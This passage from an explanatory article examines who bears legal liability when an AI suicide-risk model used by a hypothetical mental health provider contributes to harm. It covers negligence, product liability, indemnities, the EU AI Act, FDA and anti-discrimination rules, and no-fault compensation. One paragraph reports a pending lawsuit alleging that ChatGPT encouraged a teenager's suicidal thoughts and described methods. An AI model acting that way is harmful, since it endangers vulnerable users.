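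This argument is convincing where managers control the conditions that make errors likely. At the hypothetical provider, managers set the threshold, the caseload and the time allowed for each flag. A therapist given five minutes for an assessment that takes 20 can't exercise the oversight the provider says it relies on.

JMW's *AI in the NHS* argues that calls for reform are misplaced, because existing law already expects clinicians to check advice and can adapt to new tools. Employers also usually pay when staff are negligent at work, but a therapist can still spend years defending a claim and face questions from a licensing board. Existing law is fair to clinicians only if lawyers and courts examine the provider's decisions as closely as the therapist's notes.

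A provider can be vicariously liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own failures, such as buying an untested model, failing to train staff to use it, or not following up on cases the model flags. US courts call this second kind of liability corporate negligence.

### Claims against the vendor

A patient can sue a vendor for negligence, but may struggle to find out who built the faulty part. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* lists data providers, software developers, AI developers and systems integrators among the possible defendants. It warns that the need for many experts and disputes over commercially sensitive information can make a claim very expensive.

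Under product liability law, a claimant generally has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the UK, it is unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software that isn't part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggest that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not, and the same doubt applies to a stand-alone suicide model. The Law Commission is reviewing the law, and Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare* reported that the Commission planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026.

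The new EU Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the older rules still cover earlier products. A provider should check how its country has put the directive into national law. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, to presume that a product is defective if the company refuses. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

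Its definition of a manufacturer includes organisations that develop a product for their own use. If the hypothetical provider were in the EU and trained its own suicide model, a patient might be able to sue the provider as the manufacturer. A missed suicide wouldn't by itself prove a defect, since a model can work as described and still miss most deaths. An exaggerated claim about the model's accuracy would make it easier to argue that the model was defective.

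AI companies already face US lawsuits over suicides. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) predicts that these suits will focus on whether companies failed to warn of risks and hid evidence of them. In a pending California case, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. Such cases may clarify when software counts as a product, but a suicide risk model is different because its output goes to a clinician rather than directly to the patient.

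#### What an indemnity can and can't do

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. If a vendor's faulty update hides risk flags and a patient dies, the family can still sue the provider, but an indemnity lets the provider recover the money from the vendor. In England the provider may also be able to claim a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but the law firm Clyde & Co considers strong indemnities crucial.

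The contract should cover wrong or missing scores, data breaches and legal costs, and specify who controls the defence of a claim. The provider also needs to check any cap on the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $100,000, an award like the one in *Stanphill v. Ortberg* would leave the provider to pay nearly $1.4 million. An indemnity is worthless if the vendor is bankrupt and uninsured.

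The provider's own insurance may not cover harm involving AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* reports that many policies neither include nor exclude it. Before launch, the provider should get written confirmation that its policy covers the model, even if the provider trained the model itself.

### Rules that help set the standard of care

Breaking a regulation doesn't automatically make a provider negligent, but it can be strong evidence of a breach.

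#### The EU AI Act

The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Software that guides treatment is likely to count as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The rules for such devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the Commission has proposed a delay that could move this to as late as August 2028.

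#### US device rules

In the US, some clinical decision support software isn't a medical device and doesn't need FDA review. One condition of this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A suicide risk score with no explanation may not meet it. The FDA took a strict view of risk scores in its 2022 guidance but relaxed its general approach in January 2026. The vendor should state in writing whether its product is a device and why, and a provider that builds its own model should get legal advice on whether the model is one.

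#### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a rule under that section has required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Most suicide models use age and sex, so the rule still covers them if race is removed from the data. If a provider's tests show that a model misses far more suicide attempts among Black patients and the provider launches the model unchanged, those tests could be used as evidence against the provider.

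#### Professional standards

Professional bodies can discipline clinicians even if nobody sues. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) reviews the codes of four US associations, for counsellors, psychologists, doctors and social workers, alongside guidelines on AI. It proposes that clinicians use AI only if they are trained to interpret its results, and that they remain accountable for using it. Illinois goes further by banning therapeutic decisions by AI alone in law.

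Courts consider professional guidance when they decide what a reasonable clinician would do. Therapists can't audit a model's training data, so the provider should give them a short statement of what the model predicts, how often it is wrong and for which groups it works poorly. A clinician who has read this can explain a decision without claiming to understand how the software works internally.

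### Other ways to pay for harm

Under shared liability, a court divides responsibility among the people and companies that contributed to the harm. Suppose a family wins $1.5 million, and the court assigns 20% of the blame to the clinician, 50% to the provider and 30% to the vendor. If each defendant pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the family loses $450,000. If the family can collect the whole sum from any defendant, the provider bears that loss instead. The second rule protects the family better, and the provider could have checked the vendor's finances and insurance before signing the contract.

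Another proposal is a statute that would make organisations liable for their AI, as employers are for their staff. Families wouldn't have to show which programmer or manager made the mistake. Courts would still need a way to decide whether the model had performed badly enough to justify compensation, which would be difficult if its flags are usually wrong.

No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without proof of negligence. It could be quicker than a lawsuit, and clinicians would have less reason to admit too many patients to protect themselves. But the scheme would need to define which deaths qualify. Covering only flagged patients would have excluded about 98% of the suicides in the REACH VET test, while covering every suicide in care would extend the scheme beyond harm involving AI. New Zealand's general accident scheme, which doesn't require proof of fault, restricts payments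 for suicide.

Berz suggests considering no-fault schemes or proportionate liability only in areas where opaque software makes it systematically impractical to assign responsibility, and notes that such changes would probably need legislation. No-fault compensation may suit physical injuries from a clearly identified software failure better than suicides, which usually have several causes.

The hypothetical provider can treat families and staff more fairly without waiting for new laws. It can accept responsibility for harm caused by its choice or management of the model, and recover what it can from the vendor. It can also promise to support any clinician who made a reasonable decision and recorded the reasons, whether or not that decision matched the model's flag. Staff would then have less reason to send a patient to hospital just to protect themselves.
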